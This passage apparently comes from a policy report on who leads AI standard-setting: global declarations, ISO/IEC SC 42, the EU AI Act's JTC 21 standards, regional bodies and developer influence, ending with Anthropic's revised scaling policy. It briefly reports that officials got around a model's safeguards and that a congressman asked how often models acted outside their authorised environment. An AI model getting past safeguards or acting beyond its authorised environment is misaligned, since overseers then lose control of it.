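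All four absent countries are home to important AI developers: OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States, DeepSeek in China, Google DeepMind in Britain and Mistral in France. A strong AI industry gives a country the means to lead, but it may also make the government wary of an institution that could restrict its companies. The four are also permanent members of the UN Security Council and may not want a new body in which they have no special position. The list of signatories cannot show which motive mattered, or whether some governments had too little time.

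The American reason is better documented. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that President Trump told the General Assembly in the week of the launch that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The reasons Britain gave in 2025 fit less well. The British government had found security missing from the earlier text, but the Call for Control is mainly about security. The Call's proposal for an institution, however, is just as vague.

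Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch, objects to seeking a global agreement. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that governments have lost control of the companies rather than of the technology. He says a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing existing laws and making developers liable. His argument is strong against a government that has leading developers or a very large market and prefers to negotiate. It is weaker against Kenya or Iceland, which can do little to a foreign developer on their own and so have more reason to seek a common institution.

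### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later, President Macron held his own meeting. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with technical standards and test methods that keep pace with the models.

The framework is to draw on the Network's work and give special attention to cyberattacks, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to loss of control (ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026)). The signatories also promised to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in standard formats in a public repository, and to strengthen early warnings of serious incidents. Developers are to have ways of shutting down their systems, and governments are to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm and give whistleblowers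 confidential channels.

These tasks are more specific than those in the Call for Control, and some could go to SC 42, which already has a project on incident reporting. The signatories instead chose the Network, whose members work on frontier models and whose guidance does not have to pass a ballot of national bodies. The Network built its first guidance on an American draft, so the Paris Call may spread American test methods even though the American government has not signed it.

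Press reports differ on who did sign. The Canadian prime minister's office, whose list appears in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), names these:

- countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway;
- companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia;
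- civil society organisations: AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI.

Some reports mention seven companies, the number that took part in the meeting. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* includes Japan among the governments, but the only Japanese entry on the Canadian list is a company, Sakana AI. The Japanese and British prime ministers attended without signing. The American Treasury secretary also attended.

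Of the six countries that signed the Paris Call, only France had not already signed the Call for Control. The Paris Call therefore brought in companies much more than governments. None of the seven countries compared above signed it. It has no timetable or penalties, and Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that such pledges would fail without regulators to follow them up.

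Most of the countries in these two clubs are small or middle-sized and have no leading frontier developer. The Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) reports on a proposal, which Yoshua Bengio helped to write, for "mid-sized economies" to develop advanced AI together. Its premise is that countries without their own models will otherwise have to choose between dependence and weakness. Jointly demanding standards is a much cheaper way to cooperate than building models, so it may appeal to the same governments.

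A jurisdiction can join a group without wanting to lead it. Canada signed both texts, but when reporters asked whether it was taking a leading role, its AI minister, Evan Solomon, pointed to domestic legislation, according to Karadeglija. He also called Canada's role "very leading" because it was investing $150 million in Bengio's work on safer AI. That investment makes Canada a payer and may produce evidence that later standards use, but it does not give Canada control over any text.

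### Forums that China and Britain want to shape

In the same speech in July 2025, Li proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. The proposal describes the organisation as open to all and as a way to help poorer countries use AI. If the organisation wrote standards, members could follow Chinese-backed methods without waiting for ISO or the IEC, though those methods would lack the standing that ISO and IEC texts have in trade law. The Paris Call names the G7's Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments and the Call for Control among the earlier efforts it builds on, but not Li's proposal.

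China has not left the existing organisations, although rivalry would be a reason to form a separate one. It still proposes projects in SC 42 and seeks posts across ISO and the IEC. A new organisation would give it an additional forum, where it would choose the first agenda.

Britain will have a different opportunity when it presides over the G20 in 2027. Libnanews reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the Paris meeting he wanted to put AI at the forefront of the presidency and offered the expertise of the UK's AI institute. It also reports that his government hopes to advance international standards. The G20 includes the United States, China and India, none of which signed either of the autumn's declarations. But it works by consensus and has no technical committees, so the most it could realistically do is endorse methods that others write. Its members might agree to endorse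 the Network's guidance in general terms, but probably not to create a new institution.

Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain agreed with Norway to share practice on AI testing and to look for ways to support each other's initiatives in multilateral forums and international standards (Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*). Britain had not signed Norway's Call for Control, but it probably objected to the text or to the institution the text proposed, not to working with Norway on standards.

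### Which explanation fits best

Capability in the subject explains more of the roles than any other factor. It accounts for American and British influence over model testing, Singapore's part in multilingual tests and Kenya's part in fraud tests. Economic size is a poor explanation, since Singapore has led more in the Network than Japan, and Germany has held twice as many SC 42 editorships as the United States. Institutional fit helps explain why countries with a single strong national body do well in SC 42, but China also has one and has held few editorships.

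Domestic law explains little about which roles and forums the seven countries choose. This may be because the seven do not include the EU, where the need for standards is most urgent.

Rivalry between the United States and China explains the choice of forum better than the choice of role. It is consistent with China's absence from the Network and with the American refusal to accept global control of AI. It does not explain why the two countries' experts still write standards together, or why allies such as Britain and France stayed out of the Call for Control. The interests of national AI companies are at least as plausible a reason for the allies' absence.

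None of the five explanations fits Ireland well, which has a small economy but two SC 42 convenorships, because country-level explanations leave out the commitment of individuals. India is also hard to explain, since it proposes work in SC 42 and has hosted a global AI summit but has not joined the Network or either of the two clubs of 2026.

The explanations also leave out the appeal of hosting. Norway and Finland launched one declaration, France launched another within weeks, Britain coordinates the Network, and China proposed an organisation in Shanghai. A host chooses the guests and usually supplies the first draft, much as a country does when it proposes a new project in SC 42. So governments that mostly agree on substance may still create several forums, and then need the same few experts in all of them.

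## Regional bodies in Europe, Africa and South-East Asia

Regional bodies work between national standards bodies and the international ones, ISO and the IEC. In Europe, they write the standards that the AI Act relies on, and their members must adopt them. African and South-East Asian organisations have issued strategies and guides on AI, but neither region has a common AI law that standards could support.

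### From the AI Act to the Official Journal

The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff, and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. The EU has divided the work this way in product law since 1985. The route that the European Commission describes has six steps:

1. The Act states what a provider must do. Article 17, for example, requires a quality management system.
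2. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request, which they can accept or refuse. The request for the AI Act covers ten areas, from risk management to cybersecurity.
3. Experts in JTC 21 write the drafts.
4. National standards bodies collect public comments and vote on each draft at a stage called Enquiry. They normally vote again, yes or no, in a Formal Vote.
5. The Commission assesses whether the text covers the legal requirements. An annex to the standard matches its clauses to the articles of the Act.
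6. The Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal.

The sixth step creates the presumption of conformity, so an authority that doubts a company's compliance has to disprove it. Companies may comply in some other way, but then they have to show that they comply. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after its listing, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

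CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, and the Danish standards body runs its secretariat. More than 1,000 experts had joined by 2025. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith, who also convenes SC 42's joint group on testing, calls JTC 21 the largest and most inclusive committee structure anyone in the standards community has seen.

Experts join through their national bodies. EU law also gives certain organisations representing consumers, trade unions and small businesses a right to take part, though civil society groups complain that large technology companies dominate the work. The national bodies that belong to CEN must republish each European Standard as a national one and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. Companies, however, don't have to follow the standard.

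JTC 21's work for the Act concerns high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the Commission has instead endorsed a voluntary code of practice. Following the code does not create a presumption of conformity.

### The first standard to complete the route

EN 18286, on quality management, is the first AI standard to pass through all six steps. The draft went to Enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, and national bodies had until 22 January 2026 to respond. A later iTeh catalogue entry shows that a formal approval vote ended on 11 June. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

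The standard covers how a provider governs, documents and controls an AI system throughout its life. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) called it the first harmonised standard for the Act, but companies could not rely on the presumption until the Commission listed it almost three months later. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, explains that the presumption covers only Article 17. A company that follows EN 18286 still has to show separately that, for example, its data are good enough and a person can oversee the system.

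About 38 months passed between the Commission's request in May 2023 and the adoption of EN 18286. SC 42 took almost as long to develop ISO/IEC 42005, so JTC 21 was not unusually slow with its first standard. The Commission originally allowed less than two years for the whole set of requested standards.

### The Vienna and Frankfurt agreements

The Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO, and the Frankfurt Agreement between CENELEC and the IEC, let the European and international bodies share work and approve the same text in parallel. The Frankfurt Agreement dates from 2016 and replaced earlier agreements made in Lugano and Dresden.

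JTC 21 has three main options under these arrangements:

- write a European text, which may borrow from international standards;
- let ISO and IEC lead a shared project, with both sides voting on the result;
- adopt a finished international standard, with or without changes.

EN 18286 is a European text, but European national bodies also considered directly adopting an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management, between November 2025 and February 2026. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which a JTC 21 task group reviews, lists shared projects that ISO and IEC lead, including a standard for logging what an AI system does and another for using statistics to measure the robustness of neural networks.

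Europe has two standards on managing AI because ISO/IEC 42001 does not meet all the AI Act's quality management requirements, so the Commission asked for a separate one that would.

These agreements save effort and keep European rules close to those used elsewhere, but they also limit what the EU can control. In November 2025, about 20 SC 42 documents overlapped with JTC 21's 40-item programme, so perhaps half of the programme depended on a committee in which the United States and China vote and the EU does not.

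### Delegation and orchestration

A government that gives work to standards bodies gains expertise but loses some control. In *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge (2026) study how the EU handles this trade-off, using two concepts from the study of global governance. In delegation, a government grants authority to a body and can take it back. In orchestration, it enlists a body that already has its own authority, and can influence that body only by offering or withholding something.

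CEN, CENELEC and ETSI (the European Telecommunications Standards Institute) depend on EU recognition for the right to write harmonised standards. ISO and IEC could continue much as before if the EU stopped giving them priority, though with some damage to their standing.

Hennessy and Mügge treat the two ideas as ends of a scale. Even CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with their own members and mostly their own funding, and only about a fifth of their standards support EU law. The EU could in theory withdraw their authority, but it has no other body ready to do the work.

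| | CEN and CENELEC | ETSI | ISO and IEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship with the EU | Mostly delegation | Mostly delegation | Mostly orchestration |
| Hard control | Legal recognition, terms of requests, refusal to list a standard | Legal recognition, pressure to change voting rules, a lesser role in the AI request | Almost none over their work |
| Soft control | Funding, advice in meetings, agenda-setting | Funding, public criticism | Agenda-setting, priority in EU law, a non-voting liaison |

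The EU has used hard control over ETSI. In 2022 the Commission complained that some multinationals had more votes in ETSI than the bodies representing all interested parties. An EU regulation passed later that year reserved decisions on standards requested by the Commission for national standards bodies, and ETSI changed its rules. Funding for ETSI from the Commission and the European Free Trade Association also fell from just over €3 million in 2021 to just under €1.5 million in 2023. Nobody gave a public reason for the cut, so it may not have been a penalty. ETSI had 56 AI standards published or in development in November 2025, mostly on telecoms and cybersecurity, but Hennessy and Mügge found none intended as a harmonised standard for the Act.

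Soft control works less predictably. An EU expert group promoted the phrase "trustworthy AI" in 2019, and the idea later appeared in OECD recommendations and ISO documents. But a Commission official told Hennessy and Mügge that people win arguments in standards committees through knowledge rather than political pressure.

The EU can also insist on openness in CEN and CENELEC, which it cannot do in ISO and IEC. Some ISO and IEC committees have refused liaison status to the European trade union confederation and to the group that represents small businesses, though both have the right to join European committees.

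The study draws on more than 50 official documents and ten interviews with four policymakers, two JTC 21 standard-setters, two civil society representatives, a journalist and an academic. All ten spoke off the record between October 2024 and March 2025, so other researchers cannot check what they said. The legal controls and funding figures come from public documents, so they are much easier to confirm than the accounts of meetings.

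### The Commission in the working groups

The Commission normally stays out of the drafting once the standards bodies have accepted a request. It has been much more closely involved in the standards for the AI Act, because standards on bias or human oversight can affect fundamental rights as well as product safety. It told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that it was involved "much more than usual".

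Seven European Commission officials have registered as counsellors to JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises how companies apply the Act. They can attend plenaries and working groups but cannot vote. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that the officials explain the law and spot problems early but take no part in drafting.

The Commission usually relies on outside consultants to assess finished standards, but for AI it uses its own staff. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts as a trial run. The Commission later promised to assess every requested standard before it went to Enquiry.

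An adviser who will later help decide whether a text gains legal effect has more influence than an ordinary observer. In 2025 the Commission reviewed the cybersecurity draft and listed the improvements it needed. The drafting team then began an extensive rewrite, although the Commission had not drafted any of the text or voted on it. Early review also helps the experts, who would rather hear about a fatal problem before the public consultation than after two votes.

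Two standard-setters told Hennessy and Mügge that Commission officials had intervened when drafts in JTC 21 or SC 42 conflicted with the Act. The evidence about SC 42 is thin, and Hennessy and Mügge do not treat it as established. If the SC 42 claim is true, the Commission influences international texts as well as European ones, though in SC 42 it cannot threaten to withhold a standard's approval.

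### Missed deadlines and a shorter route

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, with a deadline of April 2025. When JTC 21 missed that deadline, the Commission issued a new request with a deadline of August 2026, when most high-risk duties were due to begin. Even if JTC 21 had met the new deadline, companies would have had almost no time to apply the standards.

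By September 2025 the committee did not expect to meet that deadline in full. Its secretariat told EU governments to expect the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, according to slides in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The secretariat blamed the technical difficulty, the time needed for consensus and the many experts new to drafting. The Commission blamed a shortage of technical expertise. These explanations can both be true, because a large committee can have few members who know how to write a testable requirement. That December, the datasets group was still asking for more contributions, and the risk management group was dealing with more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions.

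The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met from 14 to 16 October 2025 and adopted what they called exceptional measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two changes. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments. A standard that passed Enquiry could go to publication without a Formal Vote, with any comments held over for the next edition. The boards wanted the standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026.

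Hennessy and Mügge cite press reports that the American standards body and some European ones raised concerns, and Smith describes heated disputes over working methods, participation and governance. The drafting group took control of the text from the wider membership when the wording was easiest to change. Under the shorter route, a national body that finds a mistake at Enquiry must either vote against the whole standard or accept the mistake until the next edition.

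CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary and that every national body could still comment and vote at Enquiry. Those rights protect members against a text most of them reject, but do less for a member with a sound objection that few others share.

Hennessy and Mügge suggest that the measures would be exceptional interference if the Commission had pressed for them. But their interviews ended seven months earlier, so they had no inside account. The Commission publicly supported the measures in November, but that does not prove it had demanded them. CEN and CENELEC had their own reasons to hurry, since a failure would have given the EU a reason to use another method next time.

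EN 18286 does not seem to have used the shorter route, because its catalogue entry shows a formal approval vote. After receiving complaints, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission in November 2026 to make the standards work more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### The law waits for the standards

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk duties until standards and other support were available, with final dates in case they were not. That would have given the committees some influence over when the law took effect. The Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead:

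- 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit checks and law enforcement;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws cover, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

The change entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the original start date for the listed uses. The new law, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), cites the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on a further extension.

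If standards are still missing when the duties begin, the Commission can issue non-binding guidelines or adopt "common specifications", technical requirements that it writes itself under a power in the Act. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, drawing on documents seen by the news site Euractiv, reports that the Commission was preparing guidelines. Common specifications would give the Commission far more control, but to write them it would need the technical expertise it had sought from the standards bodies.

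### Which European standards exist

By early December 2026, EN 18286 was the only standard for the Act known to have reached the Official Journal. JTC 21 had published 18 documents by July and had 35 more in development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. Most of the published documents it names are technical reports, which set no requirements. It also names a standard on the skills of AI ethicists.

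The table shows the main document in each of the ten areas. Some drafts may have advanced since the date given.

| Area | Main document | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development, July 2026 |
| Data | prEN 18284 on datasets, prEN 18283 on bias | In development, July 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1, with ISO/IEC 24970 | In development, July 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development, July 2026 |
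| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development, July 2026 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18281 on computer vision, ISO/IEC 23282 on language | In development, July 2026 |
| Robustness | ISO/IEC 24029-3 on neural networks | International ballot, December 2025 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Sent to Enquiry, May 2026 |
| Quality management | EN 18286 | In the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development, July 2026 |

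iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as the planned publication date for the cybersecurity standard. CADE reports that several others may not arrive until April 2027, two years after the first deadline. Companies would then have about eight months before the duties for listed uses begin, and less if the Commission takes as long to list those standards as it took with EN 18286.

Estimates of how many standards the Act needs vary widely. Hennessy and Mügge count 31 of JTC 21's 40 projects as intended harmonised standards, while Smith says figures as high as 40 are wrong. The secretariat's slides name five foundational standards, plus others on narrower subjects. A company will need only the standards that apply to its system, so it is more useful to count how many of the ten areas are finished than to count documents. Only one area has a listed standard.

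### Africa

The closest African counterpart to CEN is the African Organisation for Standardisation (ARSO), an intergovernmental body based in Nairobi. It develops and harmonises African Standards to ease trade between its members, but each country decides whether to adopt them. ARSO does not appear to have published a standard specifically for AI. Kenya's national body adopted AI standards directly from ISO and IEC in 2024.

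ARSO's mandate includes coordinating its members' views in ISO and the IEC, but it cannot vote for them or tell them how to vote. Coordination would help countries that can send only one or two delegates abroad, because one expert could read an AI draft for several national bodies and share any objections with them.

The African Union (AU), a separate organisation of 55 states, endorsed a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. The strategy encourages governments to adopt national AI policies, build skills and computing capacity, and protect people from harm. It is a political plan, so it does not bind countries, and companies cannot be certified against it. The AU does not coordinate votes in ISO.

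The AU can make binding rules through treaties, but slowly. Its convention on cybersecurity and personal data, adopted in Malabo in 2014, took nine years to gain the 15 ratifications it needed to enter into force, and it binds only the states that ratify it. If an AI treaty took as long, most current standards would have been revised long before it came into force.

### South-East Asia

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024 and extended it to generative AI the following year. The guide recommends that companies assign responsibility for AI, decide how much human involvement each use needs, manage risks during development and tell users about the AI they are dealing with. It resembles Singapore's framework for companies, so Singapore, which later helped to lead the Network's joint tests, also influenced the region's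 main text on AI.

ASEAN's AI guide is voluntary for governments and companies. ASEAN has adopted binding rules in other fields, including common requirements for cosmetics that its members agreed on in 2003. It has no binding rules for AI, partly because its members differ greatly in wealth and in how strictly they want to regulate.

ASEAN's committee on standards and quality encourages members to align their national standards with those of ISO and the IEC, so it helps them follow international standards more than it writes regional ones. Each member's national standards body still casts its own vote in ISO.

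| Region | Main AI output | Does it bind members? | Votes in ISO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEN and CENELEC | European standards from JTC 21 | Yes, national bodies must adopt European Standards | Each country votes separately |
| ARSO | No known standard specifically for AI | No, adoption of African Standards is voluntary | Mandate to coordinate views |
| African Union | Continental AI Strategy, 2024 | No | No coordination |
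| ASEAN | Guides on AI governance, 2024 and 2025 | No | Alignment of standards, separate votes |

Europe coordinates its votes less than its legal framework might suggest. Hennessy and Mügge found that the Commission does little to coordinate them, partly to avoid angering non-European members or appearing to interfere. In Versailles, Germany's national body objected to two SC 42 proposals that no other EU member opposed.

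A region could gain a lot from closer coordination, because 13 "no" votes can be enough to block a draft in SC 42. Europe has many active national bodies and could plausibly reach that number. African and South-East Asian countries would first need more participating members, so sharing an expert is a more realistic aim for them than blocking a draft.

### Does commissioning a standard count as leading?

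The EU decides much of what gets written in JTC 21. It chose the ten areas, and it obtained a European quality management standard when the international one did not suit the Act. It also decides which texts gain legal effect.

The Commission has had much less control over the pace of the work, which is the other part of leading. It set two deadlines, JTC 21 missed both for most of the standards, and the EU then changed its law. A commissioning government can refuse a draft, but someone else still has to write a better one. Refusing also becomes harder as the start of the legal duties approaches, because a weak standard may then look better than none. The Commission's early reviews are partly meant to avoid having to choose between a weak standard and none in 2027.

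The EU's role therefore depends on who wrote the text. It leads on EN 18286. ISO and IEC lead the shared project on logging, and Europe follows when it adopts ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged. A government can lead while relying on outside experts, as every government does for this work, but it must be able to recognise a poor draft. The Commission's decision to assess AI standards with its own staff therefore matters more than its formal power to request them.

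The EU also pays for some of the expertise it needs. It has given CEN and CENELEC grants for the AI Act standards, and its StandICT.eu programme lists one of its German fellows as convenor for EN 18286. Across all digital subjects, the programme has distributed more than €7 million to over 900 experts, or roughly €8,000 each. That can pay for travel and some weeks of work, but not for the years it takes to draft a standard, so the experts' employers bear most of the cost.

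## States and private AI developers

A few of the companies whose employees write AI standards also build the most capable models. Governments need information that only these developers have, and the developers have to obey governments' laws.

### What each side holds

A frontier developer has four advantages over a government that wants to set standards for it:

- it knows how it trained its models, which tests they failed and which safeguards did not work;
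- it decides who may test a model before release, which version they get and for how long;
- it can pay staff to attend committees for years, in several countries at once;
- it can write, publish and replace its own safety rules without asking anyone outside the company.

Governments can turn a standard into a legal duty, refuse to buy systems that fail certain tests, keep a product off their market, and compel a company to disclose information. The AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself.

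A government has the most power over companies on its own territory. In June 2026 the United States temporarily barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models after officials discovered a way around their safeguards. Anthropic then withdrew its most advanced models from the world market for several weeks, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays Financial Times reporting.

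Even officials in a developer's home country may learn little if they cannot compel it to answer. In August 2026 a US congressman wrote to Anthropic about cybersecurity incidents involving its models, and the company replied two weeks later. In a second letter, he complained that it had withheld the logs he asked for and had not fully answered most of his questions (Casar, 2026). One question was how often its models had acted outside their authorised environment. A company does not have to answer a letter from one member of Congress, but it would have to respond to a committee subpoena.

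### Who sits in JTC 21

JTC 21 does not publish its experts' employers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 people through LinkedIn searches for those who mentioned the committee, descriptions by others of people as members, and, in a few cases, conference profiles and similar pages.

| Affiliation | People | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
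| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other or unspecified | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55 percent of the sample. More than half of the company representatives worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees in the sample, and Huawei was the only Chinese company represented.

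The sample is incomplete, and the researchers could not confirm every membership. The Commission said the committee had more than 200 experts at the time, and later counts are far higher. The researchers saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online, but consultants win clients by advertising this expertise, so LinkedIn may overstate their share. Corporate Europe Observatory, the group behind the research, also campaigns to expose lobbying by large industries and "corporate capture of decision making", as it explains in *From Huaweigate to the AI Act* (2025).

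A later survey suggested the opposite. A JTC 21 task group launched the questionnaire in March 2025, and the European Commission told the European Ombudsman about it in February 2026. In the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission did not report how many people had answered, and outsiders cannot access the platform that holds the results.

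The two findings may differ mainly because of how consultants are classified. If the 29 people in the last row of the table all worked for public bodies or for themselves, moving seven of the 24 consultants into the "independent" group would turn the 55 percent majority into a minority. Consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interests they represent, so neither count is conclusive.

### One employer, several delegations

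A company with offices in several countries can join several national standards bodies and send experts to JTC 21 through each of them. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about hearing people from seven countries voice very similar opinions, then realising they all had the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. A head of delegation has to present the position agreed by the national standards body, but can choose when to press a point and when to drop it.

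Committees have far fewer active members than their membership lists show. An officer of one national committee estimated that about twenty people followed the work and no more than five wrote the standards. A company that pays for two or three of those five has influence far out of proportion to its share of the membership.

Lists of posts by country therefore leave out who employs the people holding them. The size of Ireland's economy or industry did not easily explain its two convenorships in SC 42. Corporate Europe Observatory identified one of the two convenors, Marta Janczarski, as a Microsoft employee who had edited ISO/IEC 42001. It also described the chair of SC 42, whom the official lists record as American, as a vice-president of Huawei's research arm. Both descriptions date from January 2025, and neither is evidence that anyone broke the duty of neutrality. But Ireland's prominence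 may be partly due to an American company employing one of its convenors, and counting an American chair as a gain for the United States over China looks too simple.

### Why small companies stay away

*European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) treats the absence of small companies as a central concern. The researchers interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, with between 5 and about 4,000 employees, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. Only a small fraction took an active part in JTC 21 or its national mirror committees. Most small and medium-sized providers took part "rarely" or "irregularly", because they lacked money and staff or did not know how the process worked.

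Compliance costs also make it harder for small companies to take part in standard-setting. Some providers expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10 to 20 percent of the founders' or managers' time. A medical technology company put certification alone at more than €200,000. A company with fewer than 20 employees that faces such costs can hardly spare someone for drafting meetings, even though those meetings affect how high the costs will be. Interviewees suggested working groups designed for start-ups, and consortia in which several companies could share the work of taking part.

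The study's sponsors have interests of their own. OECD's *Making digital regulation work* identifies them as the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, which belongs to a venture capital firm. Kilian also runs a company that tests AI systems. He and his co-authors claim that large American technology and consulting companies often form the majority in standards committees. Corporate Europe Observatory's sample doesn't support this for JTC 21 as a whole. Employees of American companies made up about 9 percent of the sample, or 26 percent if every consultant is counted as American. The claim may still be true of individual meetings, since one JTC 21 expert recalled being the only European in the room.

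Small companies hold one strong position through Small Business Standards, an EU-funded association that represents them. It convenes the JTC 21 working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The group's work includes EN 18286, the first standard to gain legal effect under the AI Act.

### The reply to the charge of capture

Companies accused of capturing a committee usually reply that they take part because they have to apply the standards and know which requirements can be tested. The European Commission largely accepts this. It rejected a proposal to give JTC 21 the conflict-of-interest rules that bind its own expert groups, because those rules would exclude every company that provides AI systems.

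Companies also disagree with one another. Kilian and colleagues point out that a company which builds a high-risk system on someone else's model may try to pass its obligations on to the model's developer. The two companies would want different rules on what a developer must disclose. No company can give legal effect to a draft, since the Commission assesses every text.

Industry associations also consider existing practice a sensible starting point. In *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, Bitkom, which represents Germany's digital industry, asks for standards to use existing practice wherever possible, partly to avoid inconsistencies.

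These are good reasons for companies to have many seats, but not for hiding who employs the people in them or who pays the consultants. The committees would lose no technical expertise by publishing that information, and other members could notice when seven delegations are repeating one company's view.

### How a company's policy becomes a standard

A standards committee often starts with no draft and an open call for contributions. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in such work for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies with an internal policy can then set the standard's framework. They have less to change if the standard is close to their own policy.

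A policy can also spread without a standards committee. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the safeguards on a model to how dangerous its abilities were. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. Anthropic says its policy encouraged them, according to a summary by MarketNews. The dates are consistent with this, but Anthropic has an interest in the claim, and all three companies faced the same public pressure.

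The Frontier Model Forum makes such copying easier. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this non-profit association in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It publishes reports on how members test for dangerous abilities and write safety frameworks, and in 2025 the members agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The forum cannot approve a formal standard, but its members build many of the leading models, so a method they all use is a de facto standard even if no one else has commented on it.

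Governments then asked companies to do what some were already doing. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to say when a risk would become intolerable. The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Signatories that provide the most capable models agree to write a framework, assess risks under it and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, and Meta refused.

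Developers had some advantages in the drafting of that code. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest, but only model providers attended dedicated workshops with the chairs. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, another campaign group, saw these as "structural advantages" for large companies. Corporate Europe Observatory had expected the companies to do most of the work, but the chairs and vice-chairs, who included Yoshua Bengio and other independent experts, wrote the text.

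Legislators followed private developers in adopting AI safety frameworks. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes company frameworks as part of the basis for the EU AI Act and for frontier AI laws in California and New York. Both state laws require developers to publish a safety framework, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes.

The pledges, the code and the laws mostly standardise the form of a framework. Each company still chooses many of its own thresholds and tests, and decides which safeguards are enough. Two developers can therefore both comply while accepting very different levels of risk.

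### A standard that its author can rewrite

In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause developing and deploying more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the models reached the next level of danger.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and states that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

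Two conditional promises to delay remain. Both concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could bring about in one year as much AI progress as would take two years at the 2018–2024 rate.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
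| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | To delay until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk |

Anthropic itself judges whether either situation applies, and admits it will often lack the information to know. If one careless competitor has a similar model, neither promise applies.

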